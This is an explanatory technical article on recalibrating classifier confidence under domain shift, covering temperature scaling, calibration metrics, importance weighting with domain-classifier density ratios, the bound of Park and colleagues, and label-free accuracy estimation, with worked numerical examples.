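# Importance-weighted temperature scaling and other ways to recalibrate a model for a shifted domain

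## Calibration, temperature scaling and what a change of domain does to them

Importance-weighted temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence before it is used on data unlike the data its developers have labels for. A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or chest X-rays, into a fixed set of classes, and its confidence is the probability it gives to the class it picks. The usual correction, plain temperature scaling, needs labelled examples from the place where the model will run, and these are often unavailable. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model, for example, has thousands of scans, but labelling them takes radiologists' time. Since about 2020, researchers have developed methods that use labels from elsewhere instead, and importance weighting is the mainstream approach among them.

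Confidence matters because people and machines act on it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the case of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector is unsure. That only works if the number means what it appears to mean. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and frequency: of the predictions a model makes at 70%, 70% are right. With $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

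$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The condition concerns groups of predictions. A single prediction at 70% turns out right or wrong, and neither outcome reveals much about calibration.

In a neural network the confidence comes out of the last step. For $K$ classes the network computes $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

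$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and the confidence here is 84%.

### Measuring the error

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence (15 bins of equal width is a usual choice). Within each bin $B_m$, compare the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and average the gaps:

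$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show the direction of the difference, but subtracting mean accuracy from mean confidence does, and a positive result means overconfidence.

Two older measures look at the probability of each label and need no bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL, also known as log loss or cross-entropy) penalises a model for giving the true label a low probability, and the Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

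$$\text{NLL} = -\log \hat p_y, \qquad \text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\hat p_k - \mathbf{1}\{k = y\}\bigr)^2.$$

These scores are for one input whose true class is $y$, and a model's score is the average over all its predictions. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{k = y\}$ equals 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. This form of the Brier score ranges from 0 to 2. Some definitions divide by $K$, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

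NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can reach perfect calibration by returning the overall class frequencies for every input. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a model gives every patient a 90% probability of being healthy. Its ECE is zero, but it is useless for telling who is sick. Its Brier score is 0.18, compared with 0 for a model that always predicts the correct answer with certainty. The Brier score is worse for the first model because it includes a term for resolution, the extent to which predictions depart from the overall frequencies, as well as a term for calibration.

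ECE's second weakness is that its value depends on how one draws the bins, and the estimate can be substantially biased. For these reasons *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibrating language models that grade other models' answers, relies mainly on the Brier score and log loss and keeps ECE as a secondary check. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, defend ECE. They argue that it measures the calibration gap directly, whereas the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration and log loss can put too much weight on very small probabilities. They add that ECE's main flaw, that a useless model can still be well calibrated, does little harm when the only permitted correction is a temperature, because a temperature cannot change which class the model predicts. That seems right about this flaw,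 but ECE still depends on the bins.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were badly overconfident. A ResNet with 110 layers, trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), had an ECE of 16.5%. Part of their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it keeps lowering its training NLL by raising its confidence. During part of one training run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by test NLL.

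Their remedy begins by freezing the trained model. One then runs it on held-out labelled examples, records the logits, and looks for the single positive number $T$ that minimises the NLL after division of every logit by $T$:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\, \text{softmax}(z_i / T)_{y_i}.$$

From then on, the model divides the logits of each new input by the same $T$ before applying the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, while a temperature above 1 flattens them, towards $1/K$ for each class as $T$ grows without limit.

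Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so scaling changes neither the predicted class nor the model's accuracy.

Temperature scaling needs little data because it learns only one number. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which passes the logits through a full linear transformation. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, which they fitted on 5,000 validation images. For the 110-layer ResNet, it raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.3%. Vector scaling, which has a separate multiplier for each class, also reached 1.3%, and the multipliers it learned were nearly equal. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. It did not help on the Reuters news articles, where the ECE was already below 1%.

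What exactly does the fitted $T$ balance? Written in terms of $1/T$ the NLL is convex, so it has one minimum, and at that minimum its slope is zero. Working out the slope gives a condition that Guo and colleagues also state:

$$\sum_{i} \bigl(z_{i,y_i} - \bar z_i\bigr) = 0, \qquad \text{with } \bar z_i = \sum_{k} \hat p_T(k \mid x_i)\, z_{i,k},$$

where $\hat p_T$ stands for the probabilities after scaling. The number $\bar z_i$ is the logit one would expect the true class of input $i$ to have if the scaled probabilities were correct. The differences between actual and expected logits must cancel out over the whole set. This is a single equation about a sum over the fitting data, and it can hold while the model is overconfident on some kinds of input and underconfident on others, provided the errors offset each other.

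### Source, target and two kinds of shift

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test examples all come from one distribution. The standard set-up for domain shift has two. The source domain $p$ supplies labelled inputs, and the target domain $q$, where the model will be used, supplies only unlabelled inputs. The source temperature is the $T$ fitted on source data in the usual way. Without target labels, a practitioner can't minimise the NLL on the target or compute the target ECE, and so may not notice that the model is miscalibrated there.

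Nothing useful follows from source labels unless source and target have something in common. Two assumptions dominate the literature.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $p(x) \neq q(x)$, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, $p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x)$. For example, the developers of a bird identification app might label photographs taken in gardens at midday, while its users photograph birds at dusk. Dim photographs are then much more common, but a given photograph is as likely to show a robin as before.

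Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so $p(y) \neq q(y)$ but $p(x \mid y) = q(x \mid y)$. For example, influenza produces the same symptoms in July and January but is far more common in January. The probability of a label given the input does change in this case. Suppose a combination of fever and cough is ten times as common among people with influenza as among other patients. If 5% of patients have influenza, a patient with those symptoms has about a 34% chance of having it. If 30% of patients have influenza, the chance is 81%.

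The two assumptions call for different corrections, so *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* treats them as separate hypotheses. It also does not conclude that $p(y \mid x)$ has changed just because one correction for covariate shift failed, since the correction itself may have been poor.

### Why a source temperature fails on the target

Covariate shift can harm calibration because a real model's errors differ from one kind of input to another, and the source temperature corrects only their average over the source mix. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) observes that the shift would be harmless for a model that had learned the relation between inputs and labels perfectly, since that relation doesn't change.

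For example, suppose the bird app chooses between two species and the gap between their logits is always 3, so its raw confidence is 95% on every photograph. It is right on 90% of sharp photographs and 60% of dim ones. In the source, nine photographs in ten are sharp, so overall accuracy is 87%. Temperature scaling finds $T \approx 1.6$, which lowers the confidence to 87% and makes the source ECE zero. In the target, only three in ten are sharp, so overall accuracy falls to 69%, even though accuracy on each kind of photograph is unchanged. The app still reports 87% confidence, so the target ECE is 0.18.

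Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) show in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, calibration carries over from source to target if and only if the average true probability at every confidence level is the same in both domains. The bird app doesn't meet this condition, because photographs at 87% confidence have an average chance of a right answer of 87% in the source and 69% in the target. A large change in the inputs can still meet it. In an example from the paper, the source inputs cluster around −0.5 and the target inputs around +0.5, but the model's confidence and the true probability are both symmetric about zero. Inputs at −1 and +1 both get a confidence of 75% and have a true probability of 50%, so the model is overconfident there by the same amount in either domain. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which depends on whether the shift moves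 weight between inputs that the model scores alike but gets right at different rates.

A model recalibrated on the source can also be underconfident on the target. Pampari and Ermon drew synthetic source and target points from two Gaussian distributions, labelled both by the same rule, and recalibrated a small neural network on the source by isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function and is more flexible than temperature scaling. Among source points with a predicted probability of 70–80%, 70–80% were positive, but nearly all the target points in the same band were positive. The recalibrated model could do worse on the target than the model without recalibration.

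### How far calibration decays

Ovadia and colleagues demonstrated the problem at scale in 2019. They fitted temperatures on clean validation data, then distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set. They also replaced a growing share of the categorical entries in a data set of online advertisements from the company Criteo with random ones. The table gives the ECE at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the shifted versions of each data set.

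| Data set | No scaling | Source temperature |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 |
| ImageNet | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Criteo | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |

On images, the source temperature is still better than no temperature scaling, but much of its benefit is gone by the upper quartile. On the advertisements, it makes calibration worse throughout. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked better on images, with upper quartiles of 0.110 and 0.053, but took ten times as much computation.

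Newer models have the same problem. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on satellite images or ordinary photographs, by training a simple classifier on top of each and fitting $T$ once on 400 clean examples. On clean images the unscaled ECE averaged below 0.04. Under simulated cloud of medium severity it exceeded 0.2 for every encoder but one, and mean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34. Motion blur was much milder, with 13 of the 16 still below 0.2. Temperature scaling could not undo the increase in ECE, probably because classifiers that are nearly calibrated on clean data get a temperature near 1, which changes almost nothing. The clouds are synthetic, and heavy cloud hides what the label describes, so the cloud results represent a severe case.

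A less dramatic and perhaps more typical example comes from *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), in which Zhang, Lam and colleagues trained two networks on chest X-rays from CheXpert and applied them to MIMIC-CXR for two conditions. The source temperatures lay between 0.75 and 0.82, because the networks were underconfident on the 202 source images available for fitting. Applying these temperatures to the new X-rays hardly changed the ECE, which went from 0.022 to 0.028 in one case and from 0.049 to 0.046 in another. Average confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of network and condition, for instance from 0.721 to 0.764. Zhang and colleagues present this rise as a safety problem, and it may be one, but it was inevitable, since any temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. The nearly unchanged ECE is more informative.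 The two collections may also differ in how their images were labelled, in which case covariate shift is only part of the difference between them.

With labelled target data, one could fit $T$ there directly. The result is the oracle temperature, which researchers who hold target labels back for testing use as a benchmark. Pampari and Ermon likewise take recalibration on labelled target data as their reference. For the bird app, the oracle temperature is about 3.75, which lowers the confidence to 69%. This confidence is right only on average, since the app still gets 90% of the sharp photographs right. The same temperature would make the app underconfident at midday, with 69% confidence and 87% accuracy. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) often found this trade-off between target and source calibration on real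 shifts. The difference between the target ECE at the source temperature and at the oracle temperature is the improvement available to a method without target labels. Such a method can use the unlabelled dusk photographs, which show how the mix has changed. The density ratio measures that change as how much more common an input is in the target than in the source.

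## Weighting source examples to stand in for the target

Dim photographs make up 70% of the bird app's target but 10% of its source, so they are seven times as common in the target. Sharp photographs are a third as common. If the app's developers count each labelled dim photograph seven times and each labelled sharp one a third of a time, the weighted source has the same mix as the target. Accuracy counted this way is 69%, which is the true accuracy on the target, and the developers can calculate it without labelling any dusk photographs.

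Importance weighting extends this recount to inputs that don't fall into two distinct groups. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces the use of importance weighting under covariate shift to a paper that Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000. Twenty years later, two teams applied it to calibration.

### The identity behind the weights

Let $\ell(x, y)$ be a loss that depends on one input and its label, such as the NLL of a model at some fixed temperature. Its average over the target is

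$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(x,y)] &= \iint \ell(x,y)\, q(y\mid x)\, q(x)\, dy\, dx \\
&= \iint \ell(x,y)\, p(y\mid x)\, q(x)\, dy\, dx \\
&= \iint \ell(x,y)\, p(y\mid x)\, w(x)\, p(x)\, dy\, dx \\
&= \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the covariate shift assumption to replace $q(y \mid x)$ with $p(y \mid x)$. The third line replaces $q(x)$ with $w(x)\,p(x)$, where $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ is the density ratio. This step requires overlap, which means $p(x)$ must be above zero wherever $q(x)$ is.

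Computing the first line requires target labels, whereas the last line requires source labels and the density ratio. The ratio depends only on inputs, so unlabelled target data are enough to estimate it. The identity is exact, so any error comes from the assumptions, the estimate of $w$, or the limited number of source examples.

Pampari and Ermon prove the identity for calibration losses. They define "supp" as the set where a density is zero, so their overlap condition, that the target's support contains the source's, is correct, though it would be backwards under the usual definition.

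The average weight can reveal a failure of overlap, but not a failure of covariate shift. Setting $\ell = 1$ in the identity shows that the weights average 1 over the source when there is overlap. Suppose that 30% of the app's target photographs come from infrared cameras and the source has none. The true weights on the source then average 0.7, and the weighted loss covers only the other 70% of the target. A developer who looks at the average can notice this, unless the software has already rescaled the weights to average 1. A failure of covariate shift doesn't change the weights, because they depend only on the inputs. If the same dim photograph is less likely to show a robin in the target than in the source, the weighted loss is wrong, but the average weight is unaffected.

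The identity applies to any average over examples, including accuracy, NLL and the Brier score. ECE is not such an average, because it takes an absolute value within each bin. But each bin's accuracy and mean confidence are ratios of averages, so one can weight those averages and compute ECE from the results.

### The weighted temperature

To fit a temperature for the target, one multiplies each source example's NLL by its importance weight and minimises the result:

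$$T_w = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\, \log\, \text{softmax}(z_i / T)_{y_i}.$$

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter here, because multiplying all of them by the same constant doesn't move the minimum. The condition that the fitted temperature satisfies also has the same form as before, with weights added:

$$\sum_i w(x_i)\,\bigl(z_{i,y_i} - \bar z_i\bigr) = 0.$$

The errors still only have to cancel out overall, but they now cancel over the target's mix of inputs.

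For example, a two-class model might give every input a logit of 2 for the class it predicts and 0 for the other, so its raw confidence is always 0.88. Some of the inputs are easy and others are hard.

| | Accuracy | Share of source | Share of target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs | 90% | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Hard inputs | 60% | 20% | 80% | 4 |

When the confidence is the same on every input, the best temperature makes that confidence equal to the accuracy $a$, which gives $T = 2/\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)$. Source accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.84$, so the source temperature is 1.21. Target accuracy is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.66$, so the oracle temperature is 3.02. At the source temperature, the target ECE is $0.84 - 0.66 = 0.18$.

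In a sample of 100 labelled source examples with exactly these proportions, the model gets 72 of the 80 easy examples and 12 of the 20 hard ones right. Weighting the easy examples by 0.25 and the hard ones by 4 changes the counts to 18 right and 2 wrong for easy examples, and 48 right and 32 wrong for hard ones. The total is still 100, but 66 are now right, so the weighted temperature is 3.02, the same as the oracle's. However, the 20 hard examples now carry 80% of the weight.

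### Pampari and Ermon: weight any calibrator

Pampari and Ermon propose this weighting for post-hoc calibrators in general. These are functions that map a trained classifier's outputs to better probabilities, with parameters that minimise an average loss on held-out data. Pampari and Ermon replace only that average with a weighted one. Besides temperature scaling, they use the weighting with isotonic regression and Platt scaling. Their version of Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs and, unlike temperature scaling, can change the predicted class. In their example with two Gaussians, where they could calculate the true density ratio, weighted isotonic regression came close to what target labels would have given.

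The classifier may have been trained with domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled target inputs to improve accuracy on the target. Pampari and Ermon found that adapted classifiers also need recalibration, and that the source temperature often fails to provide it. The identity holds however the classifier was trained, so the weighting applies to these models too.

On real images, they obtain the weights from a domain classifier, a model trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. They give it the network's internal features $\phi(x)$ because comparing raw images is much harder. The loss depends on $x$ only through $\phi(x)$, so the derivation still works with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$, but it then requires that $p(y \mid \phi(x)) = q(y \mid \phi(x))$, which covariate shift in the inputs does not guarantee. In the easy/hard example, the features have to keep whatever separates easy inputs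 from hard ones. If they contain only the two logits, all inputs have identical features, every weight is 1, and the weighted temperature is the same as the source temperature, 1.21.

Pampari and Ermon expect feature weights to reduce the bias of a source calibrator but not remove it, because the source and target still differ somewhat in their features.

### Park and colleagues: minimise a bound

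Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) arrive at a weighted loss less directly in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, using a method that later papers call CPCS. Because the weights are estimates, Park and colleagues look for an upper bound on the target calibration error that holds even when the estimates are inaccurate.

Write $B$ for the Brier score of a single example. Park and colleagues measure calibration error as the average squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true label frequencies among inputs that receive the same probabilities. The Brier score is this error plus a term that can't be negative, so the target's Brier score is an upper bound on its calibration error. With $\hat w$ for the estimated weight, the identity gives

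$$\mathbb{E}_q[B] = \mathbb{E}_p[w B] = \mathbb{E}_p[\hat w B] + \mathbb{E}_p[(w - \hat w)\, B].$$

The first part is the weighted Brier score, which one can compute from source labels. The second is the damage done by errors in the weights, which one can't compute because $w$ is unknown. To control it, Park and colleagues use the fact that a product never exceeds half the sum of the two squares, and then that $B^2 \le B$ when $B$ is at most 1:

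$$\mathbb{E}_p[(w - \hat w)\, B] \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p[B^2] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p[(w-\hat w)^2] \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p[B] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p[(w-\hat w)^2].$$

What remains is the squared error of the weights, which they convert into the error of the domain classifier. Let $r$ be an equal mixture of source and target inputs, with $s = 1$ for an input from the source and $s = 0$ for one from the target. The ideal domain classifier returns $g(x) = 1/(1 + w(x))$, the probability that $x$ came from the source, and the trained one returns an estimate $\hat g(x)$, so that $\hat w = 1/\hat g - 1$. If no density ratio exceeds some number $U$, the full bound is

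$$\text{target calibration error} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[B\left(\frac{1}{\hat g(x)} - \frac12\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[(\hat g(x) - s)^2\bigr] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[(g(x) - s)^2\bigr],$$

with $\lambda = (1+U)^4$.

The first term is a weighted Brier score on the source. The second is the squared error of the trained domain classifier. The third is the squared error that even an ideal domain classifier would make, because some inputs could have come from either domain. The difference between the second and third terms measures how much worse the trained classifier is than the ideal one.

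The bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee, so its main use is to suggest what to minimise. In the easy/hard example, $U$ is 4, so $\lambda$ is 625. If the domain classifier's probabilities are off by 0.04 (root mean square), the last two terms together come to 1, and the proof assumes that $B$ is at most 1.

Park and colleagues minimise it in two steps. They first train the domain classifier, which lowers the second term, and calibrate its probabilities with a separate temperature. They then freeze the domain classifier and choose the temperature of the classifier being recalibrated to minimise the first term on held-out source data. The third term is constant. With this split, they don't need to know $U$, because $\lambda$ multiplies only terms that the second step does not change. (Their temperature multiplies the network's output, whereas Guo and colleagues divide by theirs, so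 a 2 in one paper corresponds to a 0.5 in the other.) To keep the density ratio bounded, the full method also retrains some features so that source and target look alike.

### The extra half

Since $\hat w = 1/\hat g - 1$, the factor $1/\hat g - \tfrac12$ in the bound equals $\hat w + \tfrac12$. Every source example gets its estimated weight plus one half, whatever the domain classifier thinks of it. With perfect weights the first term becomes

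$$\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(w + \tfrac12)\,B\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_q[B] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p[B],$$

so the fitted temperature suits a mixture of two parts target and one part source. In the easy/hard example the weights rise from 0.25 and 4 to 0.75 and 4.5. The 100 source examples then have a total weight of 150, of which 108 belongs to right answers. The fitted accuracy is 0.72 instead of 0.66, and the temperature is 2.12 instead of 3.02. On the target the model is overconfident by six percentage points. That is much better than the 18 points at the source temperature, but the weights in this calculation are exactly right, and more data would not help.

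Park and colleagues remark that the bound is tight when the weights are correct and the forecaster always gives the true label a probability of 1, but such a forecaster is already perfectly calibrated.

Imperfect weights don't require the added constant to be a half, either. For any positive $k$, a product $ab$ is at most $ka^2/2 + b^2/(2k)$, and Park and colleagues in effect chose $k = 1$. With $k = 0.2$, the added constant would be 0.1 and the fitted accuracy in the example 0.68. The two domain-classifier terms would become five times as large, but the second step of the algorithm doesn't use them. So the amount of source loss in the mixture depends on a choice made for convenience in the proof. The added source loss may still help in practice because it evens out the weights, reducing the ratio of hard to easy weights from 16 to 6. A practitioner who wants that effect would do better to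 choose its strength deliberately.

In at least one copy of the paper, the first term of the printed bound is an average over the target, $\mathbb{E}_q$, where the derivation gives $\mathbb{E}_p$. The subscript must be a slip, since an average over the target would require target labels, which the method is meant to do without. The derivation also assumes $B \le 1$, but the Brier score can reach 2 when summed over all classes. In that case only $B^2 \le 2B$ is guaranteed, the added constant is 1, and the fitted accuracy in the example moves to 0.75, halfway between the source and target accuracies. The constant of one half is correct if $B$ covers only the probability of the predicted class, which is the quantity that matters when recalibrating the confidence of an existing classifier.

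Requiring the ratio to stay below some $U$ is also stricter than requiring overlap. If source inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and target inputs follow one with mean 1, both with variance 1, then $w(x) = e^{x - 1/2}$. Both distributions cover the whole line, so the identity holds, but the ratio has no upper limit and the bound of Park and colleagues is infinite. Dong and colleagues list both 2020 methods among those that can't handle unbounded ratios. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the theory in this field assumes a ratio that is either bounded or known exactly.

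### Estimating accuracy without labels

When a model's confidence is calibrated on the target, its average confidence over the target's inputs estimates its accuracy there. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) use this estimate to monitor deployed models, with a method called PAPE (probabilistic adaptive performance estimation). A lender, for instance, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and may want to know sooner whether its model has become less accurate.

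Like the methods of 2020, PAPE gets importance weights from a domain classifier. It then uses the weighted source data to fit a function $c$ that turns the model's score $s$ for the positive class into a calibrated probability. To estimate accuracy on the target, it applies $c$ to the target scores and averages the probability that each prediction is right, which is $c(s)$ for a positive prediction and $1 - c(s)$ for a negative one. In the easy/hard example, with the predicted class as the positive one, $c$ turns the score of 0.88 into 0.66, so the estimated accuracy is 66%. Because the monitored model keeps its original predictions, $c$ can be any regression model, even one that changes the order of the scores.

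The function that PAPE needs is

$$c(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,y \mid f(x) = s]}{\mathbb{E}_p[w(x) \mid f(x) = s]},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's score and $y$ is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The 2024 version of the paper by Białek and colleagues leaves out the denominator, which is the factor by which a score is more common in the target than in the source. Without it, a score twice as common in the target would get twice the correct probability. The slip affects only the formula, because the weighted regression in the algorithm does the division anyway.

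Białek and colleagues also prove that, apart from sampling variation, the error of the accuracy estimate is at most the calibration error that remains on the target. They connect the method to multicalibration, a requirement from fairness research that a model be calibrated under every weighting in a large collection, such as one weighting for each social group. If the collection contains the true density ratio, a multicalibrated model is also calibrated on the target, which follows from applying the identity at each score separately. Multicalibration covers many possible shifts at once, which takes a lot of computation, while PAPE calibrates only for the shift that has occurred.

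Białek and colleagues tested it on US census data, with five prediction tasks, 50 states and five kinds of model. They trained the models on 2015 data, used 2016 data as the labelled source and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. Removing small data sets and models worse than chance left 959 combinations. The table shows the errors as multiples of the variation in accuracy that chance alone produces between batches of that size.

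| Estimate of accuracy | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 1.62 | 2.88 |
| Calibrate without weights | 1.08 | 1.75 |
| Weight the right and wrong answers directly | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 1.28 |

The best mean absolute error one can expect is about 0.8, because chance alone moves a batch's accuracy by that much on average. Most of the improvement in the first column therefore comes from using calibrated confidence, and the weights add a little more. The weights matter more in the second column, where large errors count more heavily, so they seem to help mainly in batches where unweighted calibration produces large errors.

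The third row of the table is the plain recount from the bird app. It is noisier than PAPE because each source example contributes a 0 or a 1, possibly with a large weight, whereas PAPE averages probabilities over the target. In one case that the team tested with different batch sizes, small batches hurt the plain recount most. Białek and colleagues tested PAPE only on two-class models with tabular data, and they expect it to work best when each input has few features, because density ratios are then easier to estimate.

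All of these estimates depend on the covariate shift assumption, which can easily fail in deployment. Suppose a clinic's new software records weight in pounds instead of kilograms. A recorded weight of 80 now describes a much lighter patient, so the probability of a disease given the recorded data has changed, and no weighting of the old records can correct for it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers the case where the population and data quality change together, and criticises earlier work on performance estimation for relying on strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

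Researchers have also applied the weights to conformal prediction, which gives a range of outcomes instead of a probability. It uses held-out data to set the width of the range so that the range contains the truth with a chosen frequency. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) applies the weighted method to world models, which predict how a robot's surroundings will respond to its actions. With a chosen frequency of 90%, ranges set on unweighted source data contained the truth 90.2% of the time without a shift and 55.0% under a strong one. Weights from a domain classifier raised the frequency under the strong shift by 35.9 points, to about 91%. The experiment used a controlled shift with a known density ratio, and the learned weights performed almost as well as the true ones.

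## Estimating the density ratio

The designers of the robot experiment knew the true density ratio, but on real data one has to estimate it from two samples of unlabelled inputs, one from each domain. One can estimate $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ separately and divide, but densities are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, and where $p(x)$ is small, a small error in it causes a large error in the ratio. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) describes direct estimation, which finds the ratio without estimating either density, as the dominant strategy in research on covariate shift.

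### Telling source from target

The direct method behind most importance-weighted calibration is the domain classifier. One pools $n_p$ source inputs with $n_q$ target inputs, labels each with the domain it came from, and trains a classifier to predict that label. These labels cost nothing, because everyone knows which sample an input belongs to. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ in the pool came from the source. Bayes' rule gives

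$$g(x) = \frac{n_p\,p(x)}{n_p\,p(x) + n_q\,q(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{n_p}{n_q}\cdot\frac{1-g(x)}{g(x)}.$$

Log loss and squared error are both proper scoring rules, so a classifier that minimises either of them aims at exactly this probability.

In the easy/hard example, with equally many inputs from each domain, the ideal outputs are 0.8 for easy inputs and 0.2 for hard ones, so the weights are $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and $0.8/0.2 = 4$. With 900 source inputs and 100 target inputs, the ideal outputs rise to 0.97 and 0.69 because most of the pool now comes from the source. Multiplying the resulting ratios by $n_p/n_q = 9$ brings the weights back to 0.25 and 4. Omitting this factor does not change a plain weighted temperature, which depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, but it does change the result of Park and colleagues' method, which adds one half to every weight.

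A domain classifier can be very accurate and still produce bad weights, because the weights depend on its probabilities. If it assigns an input a source probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the predicted domain stays the same but the weight falls from 99 to 49. The same increase of 0.01 from a probability of 0.5 lowers the weight only from 1 to 0.96. The domain classifier itself therefore has to be calibrated, especially on the source inputs that look most like the target.

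With equal numbers of source and target samples, the log-odds of "target" against "source" are $\log w(x)$, so an overconfident domain classifier whose log-odds are twice as large as they should be squares every weight. In the easy/hard example, the weights become 1/16 and 16, and the 20 hard examples carry 98% of the total weight. The fitted accuracy is 0.605, which leaves the recalibrated model underconfident by more than five percentage points on the target.

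This is why Park and colleagues give the domain classifier its own temperature. Dividing its log-odds by $\tau$ raises every weight to the power $1/\tau$, so $\tau = 2$ undoes the squaring. A single temperature can't fix a domain classifier that ranks inputs wrongly or is overconfident only on some of them. But the domain labels are available, so one can compute the classifier's ECE to see how much error remains. The domain classifier should not have trained on the inputs used for this test or on the source examples that receive the weights, because a flexible network can memorise its training inputs, and a memorised source input gets an output near 1 and a weight near 0.

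### From classifier error to weight error

How much damage does an error in the domain classifier do? With equal samples, $1/g = 1 + w$. The same relation connects the estimates $\hat g$ and $\hat w$, so

$$w - \hat w = \frac1g - \frac1{\hat g} = \frac{\hat g - g}{g\,\hat g} = (1+w)(1+\hat w)(\hat g - g).$$

For the slip from 0.01 to 0.02, this is $100 \times 50 \times 0.01 = 50$, the difference between 99 and 49. If neither $w$ nor $\hat w$ exceeds $U$, both factors are at most $1+U$, and squaring gives

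$$(w - \hat w)^2 \le (1+U)^4\,(\hat g - g)^2.$$

This is where the factor $\lambda = (1+U)^4$ in Park and colleagues' bound comes from. The limit $U$ applies to the estimated weights as well as the true ones, so they require the domain classifier's output to stay above $1/(1+U)$, which caps the estimated weights at $U$.

Two steps lead from here to the terms in their bound. The weight error is an average over the source, whereas the domain classifier's error is an average over the pool $r$. Half of the pool comes from the source, so $p(x) \le 2r(x)$, and changing from one average to the other costs a factor of two:

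$$\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(w-\hat w)^2\bigr] \le 2(1+U)^4\,\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[(\hat g - g)^2\bigr].$$

The one half before the weight error in the full bound cancels this factor. The ideal output $g$ is unknown, but the domain label $s$ has mean $g(x)$ at every $x$, so $\mathbb{E}_r[(\hat g - g)^2] = \mathbb{E}_r[(\hat g - s)^2] - \mathbb{E}_r[(g - s)^2]$. Multiplying the right-hand side by $\lambda$ gives the last two terms of the bound.

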